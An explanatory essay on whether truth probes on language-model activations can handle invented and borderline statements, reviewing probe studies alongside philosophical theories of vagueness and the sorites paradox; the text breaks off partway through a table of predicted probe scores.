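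The mean-difference probe does badly because its score lacks information that conformal prediction can't add. The score is a position on one line, and under the misfit formula for two labels, a statement counts as a better example of "true" the further it lies towards the "true" end. A statement can therefore come out as "neither" only if it lies near the middle of the line, however far it is from real statements in other directions.

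"False" may also be the right label for the Staakess statement. A model that has learned the name of every country could label it false because Marbate isn't one of them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell would have agreed, since he held that sentences about things that don't exist are false, while P. F. Strawson held that they are neither true nor false. On Russell's view, "Staakess is not located in Marbate" can be read as true, so a model whose labels followed his view would split the invented statements about evenly between true and false. For Gemma-2-9B's word statements, the mean-difference probe returned 47% true and 39% false, which is consistent with both Russell's view and guessing.

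The comparison is also uneven because only the three-way probe was trained on invented statements. A fairer comparison is with the simpler three-label classifier that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained on the last token alone. They measured transfer with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Trained on, then tested on the other two datasets | Mean-difference probe | Simple three-label classifier | sAwMIL, all statements | sAwMIL, without abstentions |
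|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Medicines | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Words | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement over the mean-difference probe comes from having a third label and examples of it. When sAwMIL has to label every statement, it beats the simple classifier by only 0.02 to 0.04. Its more complex training matters more when nobody knows which token to read. If both probes use all the tokens, the simple classifier falls to between 0.24 and 0.40.

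Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites, because the "true" and "false" directions their probe found aren't exactly opposite. Their training method alone could produce this result. Suppose each activation consisted of two numbers, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). Truth and falsehood would then be perfect opposites. But the classifier for "true" has to exclude invented statements as well as false ones, so the direction that separates them with the widest gap is (1, −1). The direction for "false" is likewise (−1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. The finding is therefore good evidence for a second dimension that separates invented statements from true and false ones, but weak evidence about whether models represent truth and falsehood as opposites.

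Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether models use the "true" direction. They shifted the activation along that direction just before a statement's final words, then compared the resulting change in the probability of the correct ending with the change for a random ending. The two changes differed by 0.44 standard deviations for sAwMIL's direction and 0.16 for the mean-difference direction. They didn't run this test on the "neither" direction, so it is still unclear whether models use it.

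### Treating invented and fictional statements as true

The Staakess statement is unfamiliar, and it is also neither true nor false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, separated these two properties by adding statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, probably appears many times in models' training data. Other fictional statements used imaginary diseases and words from Dothraki, a language invented for a television series.

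Researchers measured how much a model's judgments about real facts change when invented or fictional statements are counted as true. In one version, they relabelled these statements "true" and retrained a sAwMIL probe, leaving the model and its activations unchanged. In the other, they used no probe but presented the statements to the model as true in a prompt, then asked it about real facts.

Their main measure is the retraction rate, the share of true statements initially labeled "true" that lose that label after retraining. If the first probe labels 1,000 true statements "true" and the retrained one no longer does so for 80 of them, the rate is 0.08.

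Across 21 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, prompts with invented statements often produced more retraction than prompts with fictional ones, but the rates varied widely between models. When Dies and colleagues retrained the probe instead, retraction rates were almost always below 0.10. Invented statements again often caused more retraction than fictional ones, at least for medicines and words.

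An earlier version of the study, with 16 models, found a larger effect on the probes. Relabelling invented statements changed 40.6% of the probes' judgments about word meanings, and for some models it reversed more than half of the judgments that had been "true". The later results make that figure hard to rely on, and suggest that a linear boundary can usually include the invented statements without excluding many true ones.

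Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. They measured the probability each model gave to the tokens naming the things in a statement. True and false statements scored highest, fictional ones lower, and invented ones lowest. Spelling doesn't seem to be the cause, because a second set of invented names, built from the letter patterns of fictional names, was just as unfamiliar and also caused a lot of retraction.

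The positions of the activations suggest why relabelling unfamiliar statements would disturb a probe. In the earlier version, Dies and colleagues measured how far one group of activations would have to move to match another. For cities, the distance from the true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones. A probe's boundary can include a distant group without changing much near the true statements. Invented statements lie close to both the true and the false ones, so including them can tilt the boundary between the two.

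This explanation works less well for the prompts, where invented and fictional statements differed most clearly. A model given a list of nonsense names presented as facts may change its answers because it treats the exercise as a game or the prompt as unreliable. Familiarity was also confounded with every other difference between fiction and nonsense. A stronger test would be to teach a model about some invented towns and check whether the retraction then shrinks.

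### Is a disputed claim like an invented town?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that probes need a third label because a model may lack support for some statements, including contested claims and underspecified ones. However, the "neither" statements in their experiments are all about invented things. In their results, "neither" means that the model has no information for or against a statement, which is a poor description of most claims without an easy answer.

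A model's training data contains many arguments for and against the claim that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so the model's support might be 0.5 for the claim and 0.5 for its negation. With thresholds of 0.8, the definition puts this claim in the same class as the Staakess statement, for which both values are 0.05. But a classifier trained on statements like the Staakess one won't necessarily recognise the minimum wage claim. "A man who is 178 cm tall is tall", "Eating meat is wrong" and a forecast of the Bitcoin price also consist of familiar words about familiar things. If the "neither" classifier mainly detects unfamiliar names, it will miss all four, and the probe may return "true" or "false" as readily as it does for Riga.

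The results on real medicines support this worry. The medical dataset includes drugs as obscure as PR-104, an experimental cancer treatment, and small models can't have learned about all of them well. By the threshold definition, some statements about these drugs should count as neither. Yet across all models and datasets, the three-way probe gave that label to at most 4% of the true statements and 3% of the false ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it labelled 12% of the true medical statements "false" and almost none "neither". The training labels help explain this, because every statement about a real drug was marked true or false whether or not the model had learned about the drug. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier work for the same practice.

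They acknowledge that someone still needs to check whether invented statements capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. They suggest, for example, using facts that became known only after a model's training. Dies and colleagues list disputed and opinion-based claims as future work.

### A sentence that no probe can label correctly

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that even with more labels and better examples, no probe can be right about every sentence, whether its boundary is flat or curved. The argument adapts the liar paradox, which comes from sentences such as "This sentence is not true". Alfred Tarski used the paradox to show that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences.

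Jansma's version of the liar paradox is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe returns "true", the sentence is false, because it claims that the probe returns "false". If the probe returns "false", the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument works in any language that can describe the probe and its output, including English.

A third label doesn't help. If the probe returns "neither", it didn't return "false", so the sentence is false and "neither" is the wrong label. If the probe abstains, it makes no mistake, but it leaves a false sentence unlabelled. So no probe can label every sentence without error.

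Jansma also considers scores between 0 and 1. Suppose "This sentence is not true" has the score x. Since it denies its own truth, its score should also be 1 − x, so x = 0.5. This is consistent, and gives another reason why a statement might score 0.5. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, but if its score is 0.5 or more, it is false and should score 0.

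Jansma trained a probe on the small model Qwen3.5-4B using 120 sentences. The probe correctly classified 94% of 36 new sentences, as well as "This sentence is written in English", but its scores on liar-like sentences were scattered. Jansma calls this a toy example. The scatter adds little to the argument, because a probe trained on a few plain sentences might score any strange input erratically.

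The argument is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. It produces one kind of sentence that a given probe gets wrong, but doesn't set a minimum overall error rate. Once the probe has returned "false", a person or a second probe can correctly label the sentence true. People have the same limitation, since nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" Claims about wages, tall men, eating meat or next month's Bitcoin price don't refer to a probe's output, so the argument doesn't rule out a probe that is right about all of them.

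## What do theories of vagueness say about borderline statements?

A man who is 180 cm tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, however carefully we measure him. Philosophers call him a borderline case of "tall", and call a word vague if it has borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* uses this example and says that the question whether he is tall has no absolute answer. Philosophers disagree about why he is a borderline case. Some think that "He is tall" is true or false but nobody can know which. Others think it is neither, or both, or true to some degree.

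Philosophers test theories of vagueness on the sorites paradox, which the Greek philosopher Eubulides probably devised in the 4th century BC. The name comes from the Greek word for "heap", because the original puzzle asked how many grains make a heap.

### Four hundred small steps

Imagine 401 men in a line. The first is 160.0 cm tall, each man is 1 mm taller than the one before, and the last is 200.0 cm tall. The paradox has 401 premises:

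- Premise 1: A man of 160.0 cm is not tall.
- Premise 2: If a man of 160.0 cm is not tall, then a man of 160.1 cm is not tall.
- Premise 3: If a man of 160.1 cm is not tall, then a man of 160.2 cm is not tall.
- And so on, up to premise 401: If a man of 199.9 cm is not tall, then a man of 200.0 cm is not tall.
- Conclusion: A man of 200.0 cm is not tall.

The first premise is plainly true and the conclusion is plainly false. The argument uses only one rule, modus ponens, which infers "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The other 400 premises are hard to deny because "tall" seems too imprecise for a millimetre to matter. The same steps in reverse, starting from the man of 200 cm, would prove that a man of 160 cm is tall.

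A shorter version replaces the 400 conditional premises with one general premise: for every man in the line but the last, if he is not tall, then the next man is not tall either. This premise is awkward to reject in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, because its falsity implies that somewhere in the line a man who is not tall stands next to a man who is tall but only 1 mm taller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most theorists think that the argument contains a mistake that we can find. They have to identify the mistake and explain why the premises look so convincing.

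### Ambiguous, general and relative words

Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity and generality. Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, separated the three by giving different definitions of "nice" as a description of whole numbers. If a number is nice when it is greater than 15 and not nice when it is less than 13, the word is vague, because the definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. If "nice" has two separate definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", it is ambiguous. If it simply means "greater than 15", it is general, because it covers infinitely many numbers, but it has no borderline cases.

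"Taller than 180 cm" is general in this way. Égré and Spector (2024) contrast it with the vague word "tall" in *Explaining vague language*. They also point out that two precise words can overlap. A square is a clear case of both a rectangle and a rhombus, not a borderline case of either.

A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning of "bank" she had in mind, but this doesn't work for vagueness, because no ordinary meaning of "tall" has an exact cut-off. If she says she will call men tall from 178 cm upwards, she is giving the word a new meaning.

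"Tall" also depends on context, since a man of 178 cm is tall for a jockey but not for a basketball player. Naming the comparison group doesn't remove the borderline cases, because "tall for a basketball player" has them too, at greater heights.

### A hidden cut-off

Epistemicists hold that "tall" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover. Timothy Williamson writes in *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997) that a borderline statement "is true or false, and we cannot know which." Suppose the cut-off is 178.4 cm. Then the man of 178 cm is not tall, the premise "If a man of 178.3 cm is not tall, then a man of 178.4 cm is not tall" is false, and the other 400 premises are true. Epistemicists can therefore keep classical logic unchanged.

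Williamson's *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* explains why we can't know the cut-off. What a word means depends on how people use it, and they could easily have used "tall" a little differently. If they had, the cut-off might have been 177.9 cm, and "He is tall" would have been true. Someone who judges that the man is not tall is therefore right only by luck, and so doesn't know it. The same judgement about the man of 160 cm isn't lucky in this way, because no slight change in usage would make "He is tall" true of him.

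But it is hard to see what could put the cut-off at 178.4 cm instead of 178.5 cm. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, said that epistemicism "would hardly seem better than a superstition" if Williamson and Roy Sorensen hadn't begun to explain such things. Williamson replies that usage fixes the cut-off in a way too complicated to calculate, and that no rival theorist can calculate meanings from usage either. He adds that a statement is false unless something makes it true, so if usage favours neither "tall" nor "not tall", the man is not tall. Philosophers still dispute whether this default is enough.

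Another objection is that our hesitation doesn't feel like ignorance. Dorr, in *Vagueness without Ignorance*, asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is pretty full. We don't want to say yes or no, and Dorr thinks that even someone who knew all the relevant facts wouldn't want to. We also hesitate over whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but more facts would help on that question. An epistemicist can answer that someone who knew all the facts would also know the cut-off, but this assumes that there is one.

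### True however we draw the line

Fine (1975) treats vagueness as a gap in meaning rather than in knowledge. We could make "tall" precise in many ways without contradicting its clear uses. Suppose there are 100 acceptable cut-offs, from 174.1 cm to 184.0 cm in steps of 1 mm. On Fine's theory, called supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

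The man of 178 cm counts as tall under the 40 cut-offs at or below 178.0 cm and as not tall under the other 60, so "He is tall" is neither true nor false. "He is tall or not tall" is true because it holds under all 100 cut-offs.

Each of the 100 conditional premises about neighbours between 174.0 cm and 184.0 cm is false on one cut-off, the one that falls between the two men, and true on all the others. Those premises are therefore neither true nor false, and the other 300 are true. Supervaluationists call the general premise false, because every cut-off falls between some pair of neighbours, but they don't call any of the conditional premises false.

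This has an odd result. It is true that some man is the first tall man in the line, but there is no man of whom it is true that he is the first. In symbols, where T means "it is true that" and F(n) means "man n is the first tall man",

T(∃n F(n)) holds, but ∃n T(F(n)) does not.

Fine compares this to an ambiguous sentence. Suppose John went to a river bank but not to a financial bank. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings of "bank", although neither half is true on both meanings. Critics reply that logicians normally settle what an ambiguous sentence means before they call it true. Rosanna Keefe, another supervaluationist, accepts that such results are counterintuitive but argues that the theory as a whole does better than its rivals.

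A second difficulty concerns truth. It seems obvious that "He is tall" is true if and only if he is tall. Supervaluationists also accept that he is either tall or not tall. Together, these claims imply that either "He is tall" or "He is not tall" is true, which supervaluationists deny when he is a borderline case. They can reply that "He is tall" and "'He is tall' is true" each follow from the other, but reject the "if and only if" statement. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) instead gives up the claim that borderline statements lack a truth value. Williamson had argued that this would turn supervaluationism into epistemicism, but the paper argues that it doesn't.

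### Forty per cent true

Degree theorists say that statements can be more or less true, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). A simple way to choose the degree is to take the share of acceptable cut-offs on which the statement is true, which makes "A man of 178 cm is tall" true to degree 0.4. This number isn't the chance that he will turn out to be tall. How confident we should be in a borderline statement is a separate question.

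Many degree theorists calculate the degree of a compound from the degrees of its parts:

- not A = 1 − A
- A and B = the lower of the two
- A or B = the higher of the two
- if A then B = 1, minus the amount by which A exceeds B

"A man of 178.0 cm is not tall" is true to degree 0.60, and "A man of 178.1 cm is not tall" is true to degree 0.59. The premise that links them is therefore true to degree 0.99. Degree theorists reject 100 of the conditional premises, but only in the sense that they count each one as slightly less than fully true. This is an attractive explanation of why each step looks harmless even though the conclusion is absurd.

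Dorothy Edgington's version uses degrees that combine like probabilities. In a valid argument, the amount by which the conclusion falls short of 1 therefore cannot exceed the sum of the premises' shortfalls. If each conditional premise only denies that the line falls between two neighbours, each of the 100 doubtful premises falls short by 0.01. These shortfalls add up to 1, which is just enough for the conclusion to be completely false.

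One objection is that the figure of 0.4 is arbitrary. The curve in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is based on cut-offs that vary around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, which would give this man 0.34. Doubling the standard deviation would give 0.42. The way people use "tall" doesn't seem to favour any of these numbers. Nicholas Smith, who defends degrees of truth, agrees that usage doesn't determine a single assignment of degrees, and he allows many acceptable ones. That answers the objection, but it also means that the man has no single degree of tallness.

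### A middle value, or both values at once

A simpler proposal is to add a third value, "indeterminate". Stephan Körner and Michael Tye have defended versions of it. On the usual rules, an "and" statement is false if either part is false, true if both parts are true, and otherwise indeterminate. An "or" statement is true if either part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise indeterminate. If the men from 174.1 cm to 183.9 cm are borderline, 100 of the conditional premises are indeterminate and none is false. The general premise is indeterminate too, so not all of the argument's premises are true.

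But the theory now has two sharp lines instead of one, between 174.0 cm and 174.1 cm and between 183.9 cm and 184.0 cm. Tye responds that the language used to state the theory is itself vague, so "true" and "indeterminate" have no sharp borders either. This avoids the two lines, but the words meant to explain vagueness are then vague themselves.

Other philosophers say that a borderline statement is both true and false. Under subvaluationism, which goes back to the logician Stanisław Jaśkowski, a statement is true if at least one acceptable cut-off makes it true, and false if at least one makes it false. "He is tall" is both true and false, since 40 cut-offs make it true and 60 make it false. "He is tall and not tall" is only false, because no cut-off makes it true.

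Subvaluationists accept all 401 premises of the long argument and reject modus ponens. The last doubtful step shows how it fails:

- "A man of 183.9 cm is not tall" is true on one cut-off, 184.0 cm.
- "If a man of 183.9 cm is not tall, then a man of 184.0 cm is not tall" is true on the other 99.
- "A man of 184.0 cm is not tall" is true on none.

The general premise is false on every cut-off, so they do reject the shorter version's premise.

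David Ripley and Zach Weber have proposed a different logic for vague words. It has the same three-valued rules, but the middle value means "both true and false". On this view, even "He is tall and not tall" is both true and false if the man is borderline tall.

Fine objects that making a word more precise shouldn't change a statement's truth value. We could sharpen "tall" to make "He is tall" true or to make it false, so Fine concludes that it was neither before. Subvaluationists can answer that their logic is the mirror image of supervaluationism. Theirs allows two true statements whose conjunction isn't true, while supervaluationism allows a true "or" statement with no true part. It is hard to see why one would be tolerable and the other not. Fine concedes that the dispute between "both" and "neither" may be purely verbal.

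### A cut-off that moves

Contextualists explain the paradox by saying that what "tall" applies to changes during the argument. Delia Graff Fara held that what a vague word applies to depends on the speaker's interests. Someone choosing a cherry tree for her garden will treat two trees of nearly the same height as equal, because telling them apart isn't worth the effort. While she compares them, the cut-off for "tall" can't fall between them.

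On Fara's view, each conditional premise is true while someone is considering it, because the cut-off is then somewhere else. The general premise is false, because there is always a cut-off somewhere in the line. "A man of 178 cm is tall" is true or false depending on the speaker's interests at the time. The theory is therefore also a form of epistemicism, with a hidden cut-off that moves.

Stewart Shapiro gives speakers more freedom. If someone says that the 178 cm man is tall and nobody in the conversation objects, he counts as tall in that conversation. Another group could just as correctly decide that he is not. A speaker who walks along the line from 160 cm will eventually switch from "not tall" to "tall", and will then take back what she said about the last few men she called "not tall". Diana Raffman and two psychologists observed this kind of backtracking in an experiment. Shapiro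 combines this account with a form of supervaluationist logic and also rejects the general premise.

Jason Stanley objects that we can state the paradox so that no change of meaning is possible, such as "If that man isn't tall, then that one isn't either, and if that one isn't, then that one isn't either", and so on. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", both halves must be about the same time, and by the same reasoning "tall" must keep one meaning throughout. Raffman replies with "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", in which the standard for "big" changes. This shows that the standard can change in such sentences, but it changes here because elephants and fleas belong to different comparison groups, which isn't true of neighbours in the line.

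### Penumbral connections

| Theory | "He is tall" | "He is not tall" | "He is tall and not tall" | "He is tall or not tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | True or false, but unknowable | The opposite value, also unknowable | False | True |
| Supervaluationism | Neither | Neither | False | True |
| Degrees, lower/higher rules | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Degrees, Edgington's rules | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
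| Three values | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Subvaluationism | Both | Both | False | True |
| "Both" as a middle value | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Contextualism (Fara) | True or false, depending on interests | The opposite value | False | True |
| Contextualism (Shapiro) | Neither until someone decides | Neither until someone decides | False | True |

All the values are for the man of 178 cm. On most theories, "He is tall and not tall" is simply false. On some, such as supervaluationism and Edgington's theory, it is simply false even though neither part is. Wherever we draw the line for "tall", the same man can't be on both sides of it. Fine calls this kind of logical link between borderline statements a penumbral connection, after the penumbra, or shadowy edge, of a word's meaning.

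The lower/higher rules miss this connection, and so would any other rule for "and" that used only the degrees of the two parts. A man of 179 cm is tall on 50 of the 100 cut-offs, so "He is tall" and "He is not tall" both have degree 0.5. "He is tall and he is tall" should also have degree 0.5, since it only repeats the first part, while "He is tall and he is not tall" should have degree 0. But both combine 0.5 with 0.5, so any such rule must give them the same result. Fine made the same argument against three-valued logic, using the example of a blob on the border between pink and red.

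Defenders of the lower/higher rules can point out that some people describe borderline men as "tall and not tall", which fits a degree of 0.4 better than 0. The rules are harder to defend when a sentence is about two men of different heights. They also give degree 0.4 to "The man of 178 cm is tall and the man of 179 cm is not", and anyone who said that would seem not to understand the word "tall".

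"Or" causes a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, we can comfortably say that a borderline man is "either tall or of average height" even when we wouldn't assert either part. If the parts have degrees of 0.4 and 0.6, the rule that takes the higher degree gives the whole statement only 0.6. Edgington's rules give it 1, provided that exactly one of the two descriptions applies wherever we might draw the line.

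### Where does the borderline begin?

Most rows of the table depend on the assumption that the man of 178 cm belongs to a definite group of borderline men. With the 100 cut-offs above, this group starts at exactly 174.1 cm, and a man of 174.0 cm is clearly not tall. A sharp line there is as hard to believe in as a sharp line between tall and not tall. "Borderline" seems to have borderline cases too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

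Inventing a new word for the middle group doesn't eliminate borderline cases. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, quotes Michael Dummett's example of hills and mountains. If we use "eminence" for anything that is neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain, there will be things that are neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences, and so on without end.

Fine writes DA for "definitely A" and defines "it is indefinite whether A" as

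IA = not DA and not D(not A).

If A is "He is tall", then IA means that he is a borderline case, and IIA means that he is a borderline case of a borderline case. To allow for the second kind of case, Fine treats "acceptable cut-off" as vague too. There are then many acceptable sets of cut-offs instead of one, many acceptable collections of such sets, and so on. This removes the sharp boundary at 174.1 cm, but only by repeating the construction endlessly.

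Degree theorists face the problem at the point where the degree first rises above 0. They also draw many more lines than anyone else, such as the one between men who are tall to at least degree 0.4 and the rest. Mark Sainsbury commented that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A degree theorist can answer that the extra lines improve the model, just as extra sides make a polygon a better model of a circle, even though no polygon is a circle.

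Epistemicists have less trouble here. They define a borderline case as one where we can't know the answer. The argument from luck applies to this knowledge too, so we can't know exactly where our knowledge of who is tall ends, just as we can't know exactly where "tall" begins. Epistemicists still need a sharp line where that knowledge ends, but they already accept that vague words have sharp boundaries.

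Some philosophers, including Wright, doubt that there is an endless series of borderlines. They note that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Others reply that such phrases are meaningful and that people avoid them because they are confusing.

In his 2020 theory, Fine abandons the idea that a single man can be borderline and attributes vagueness to the whole line of men instead. Someone who walks along the line must suspend judgment somewhere, but not about any particular man. Holliday (2024) explains in *Vagueness and the Connectives* that this lets us say without contradiction that the first man is not tall, that the last man is, and that there is no sharp line between any two neighbours. In classical logic, those three claims are inconsistent. To allow them, Fine gives up the law that every statement of the form "He is tall or not tall" is true, which his earlier theory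 was designed to keep.

### What a true-or-false label presupposes

A truth probe trained on two labels, "true" and "false", needs one of them for "A man who is 178 cm tall is tall". Epistemicists hold that one label is correct but that whoever chooses it is guessing. Supervaluationists and defenders of a third truth value hold that both labels are wrong. On a degree theory, if the statement is true to degree 0.4, labelling it "false" rounds that down to 0. Subvaluationists hold that both labels are correct, so choosing one leaves out the other. Contextualists hold that a label can be correct only for a particular conversation or set of interests, which the dataset would have to record.

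## How could one tell what a probe measures on a borderline statement?

"A man who is 178 cm tall is tall" has no agreed label, but researchers could still learn something about what a probe measures by comparing its scores for that statement, its negation and compounds of the two. Philosophers disagree about how confident we should be in borderline statements, and their answers predict different patterns of scores.

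### Half-believing that a man is tall

Suppose we don't know Ben's height, but someone picked him at random from a group in which 40% of the men are 200 cm tall and 60% are 160 cm. Our credence should be 0.4 that Ben is tall, 0.6 that he is not tall, 0 that he is tall and not tall, and 1 that he is tall or not tall. Measuring Ben would settle whether he is tall. Now suppose we know that Adam is 178 cm tall. This doesn't settle whether he counts as tall, and measuring him again wouldn't help.

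An epistemicist who thinks there is a 40% chance that the hidden cut-off for "tall" is 178 cm or lower will have the same four credences for Adam as for Ben.

Stephen Schiffer thinks our attitude to Adam is different in kind. He calls it vagueness-related partial belief, as MacFarlane explains in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*. It reflects ambivalence instead of uncertainty, and it doesn't follow the laws of probability. If we toss two fair coins, our credence that both will land heads should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But suppose the first coin is borderline shiny, the second is borderline old, and we half-believe each description. Schiffer's rule for "and" takes the lower of the two degrees, so we should also half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old.

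MacFarlane finds this plausible. Someone who half-believes that Harry is bald, that he is thin and that he is nice doesn't seem irrational if he also half-believes that Harry is all three. If he multiplied the degrees instead, his degree of belief in a long list of such descriptions would approach 0. But the rule has the same problem with two men of different heights as the degree theories that use it. Schiffer's rules for combining ambivalence with ordinary uncertainty also conflict with each other. In one of MacFarlane's examples, four degrees of belief that should add up to 1 add up to 0.97.

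Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, keeps a single kind of belief but lets the credences in a statement and its negation add up to less than 1:

Q(A) = P(DA), so Q(A) + Q(not A) = 1 − P(A is indeterminate)

Q is our credence, DA means "determinately A", and P is an ordinary probability function that Field uses only to calculate Q. Suppose P gives 0.1 to "Adam is determinately tall", 0.3 to "Adam is determinately not tall" and 0.6 to neither. Our credences that he is tall and that he is not tall are then 0.1 and 0.3, but our credence that he is tall or not tall is still 1. If we are certain that he is a borderline case, the first two credences fall to 0. Nothing about Ben is indeterminate, so our credences that he is tall and that he is not tall still add up to 1.

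Nicholas Smith's formula covers both men. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, quotes it as "degree of belief is expected truth-value". To apply it, we multiply each possible degree of truth by its probability and add the results. "Ben is tall" gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If "Adam is tall" is true to degree 0.4, it also gets 0.4 because we are certain of his height. The two cases differ for "tall and not tall". Under the lower/higher rules, this statement is true to degree 0.4 for Adam but completely false for Ben, whether he is 160 or 200 cm tall.

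### What people say about borderline men

Language models learn from human text, so a probe might track how people talk about borderline cases, which needn't match any of these accounts.

Bonini and colleagues asked 652 students at Italian universities where they would draw the line for "tall" and other vague words. One group gave the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and another gave the greatest height that makes it false. In the first trial the averages were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm, a gap of about 11 cm. Bonini and colleagues argued that people think there is a sharp line somewhere in the gap but would rather say nothing than make a mistake. In *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), Alxatib and Pelletier replied that theories on which borderline statements are neither true nor false fit the gap at least as well.

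They also ran an experiment that included the contradictions Bonini and colleagues hadn't asked about. They showed 76 students at a Canadian university a picture of five men in a police line-up and asked them to mark four statements about each man "true", "false" or "can't tell". Nearly everyone agreed about the shortest and tallest men, but the answers for the man of 5'11" (180 cm) were very different.

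| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted "tall and not tall" than accepted "not tall", although the first statement includes the second. This violates both the laws of probability and the lower/higher rules. Of the 34 students who accepted the contradiction, only one called both parts true, and 11 called both false.

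Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people normally read "tall" strictly, as "tall wherever we draw the line". Nobody could be both tall and not tall on that reading, so listeners switch to a looser one, "tall on some ways of drawing the line and not on others", which describes a borderline man. The explanation remains disputed. In *Pragmatic Interpretations of Vague Expressions*, Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2015) respond to a problem that critics found in their earlier account.

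Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, found a similar pattern with degrees of agreement. He showed 149 American undergraduates seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the circle closer to the square in each successive pair. Each student rated one of four sentences, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square", for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Average agreement was highest for the third pair, at 4.1, but students disagreed about which pair deserved the highest rating. Most gave at least one pair a 6 or 7. Under the lower/higher rules a contradiction can't be more than half true, so these students agreed more strongly than one would expect from those rules. Only 14 students gave every pair a 1, as someone who rejects all contradictions would.

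The phrase "both is and isn't near the square" contains "near" only once, which makes it harder to argue that the word changes its meaning halfway through such sentences.

### Language models on vague words

Research on language models and vague words has mostly examined the models' outputs. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) tested a version of RoBERTa, an early language model, that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was given the temperature of a place and asked whether it followed that the place was freezing, cold, cool, warm or hot. For a living room at "70 degrees", with no unit given, its scores were 0.93 for "cool", 0.90 for "warm" and 0.71 for "hot".

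The model's scores generally changed gradually with temperature but were noisy. At 50°C, it scored "cold" higher than "hot". The scores for "hot" were close to the square of those for "warm", which is how fuzzy logic traditionally treats "very warm". Misra and Rayz warn that the scores are probabilities that one sentence follows from another and can't be read directly as degrees of warmth.

A more recent experiment, *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), had Anthropic's Claude Haiku turn vague words about intensity into numerical settings. The model kept the words roughly in order from weak to strong but lost many finer distinctions. When the prompt included the current settings, those settings affected the result more than the choice of word did. Near the limits of what was possible, the model switched between acting, hedging and declining to act.

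Neither experiment measured activations. A literature search found no truth probe run on a sorites series and no study of how activations change as a vague word gradually stops applying, although such work may exist.

### Why a smooth curve isn't enough

The obvious experiment would be to run a probe on "A man who is h cm tall is tall" for every height from 160 to 200 cm. The scores would probably rise smoothly, and it would be tempting to read them as degrees of truth. But a linear probe produces a smooth curve whenever activations shift gradually. Suppose they move in equal steps along the truth direction as h increases, so that the number entering the logistic function rises from −4 at 160 cm to 4 at 200 cm. Then

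score(h) = σ((h − 180)/5)

and Adam gets σ(−0.4), or about 0.40. This happens to equal his degree of tallness on the earlier example's 100 cut-offs, but the match means nothing. If the same steps were half as large, he would get 0.45. The activations might also be tracking the size of the number instead of tallness.

A smooth curve is also compatible with a sharp boundary. Égré models people's judgments of "tall" by combining a noisy impression of height with a personal criterion. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, collected 16,800 ratings of sentences such as "Tom had his birthday recently". They modelled the gradual changes in these ratings by assuming that words like "recently" have sharp but unknown boundaries. Their model predicted the ratings about as well as a model with a separate bell curve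 for every combination of word and event.

Compound statements are more informative. Emerson (2020) points out in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* that degrees of truth and probabilities differ little for a single word, since both are numbers from 0 to 1, but behave differently in whole sentences.

### The missing experiment

A better experiment would score four statements at each height: that the man is tall, that he is not tall, that he is tall and not tall, and that he is tall or not tall. For Adam, the accounts predict the following scores.

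| What the score tracks | Tall | Not tall | Tall and not tall | Tall or not tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence about a hidden cut-off | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Schiffer's or Smith's partial belief | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
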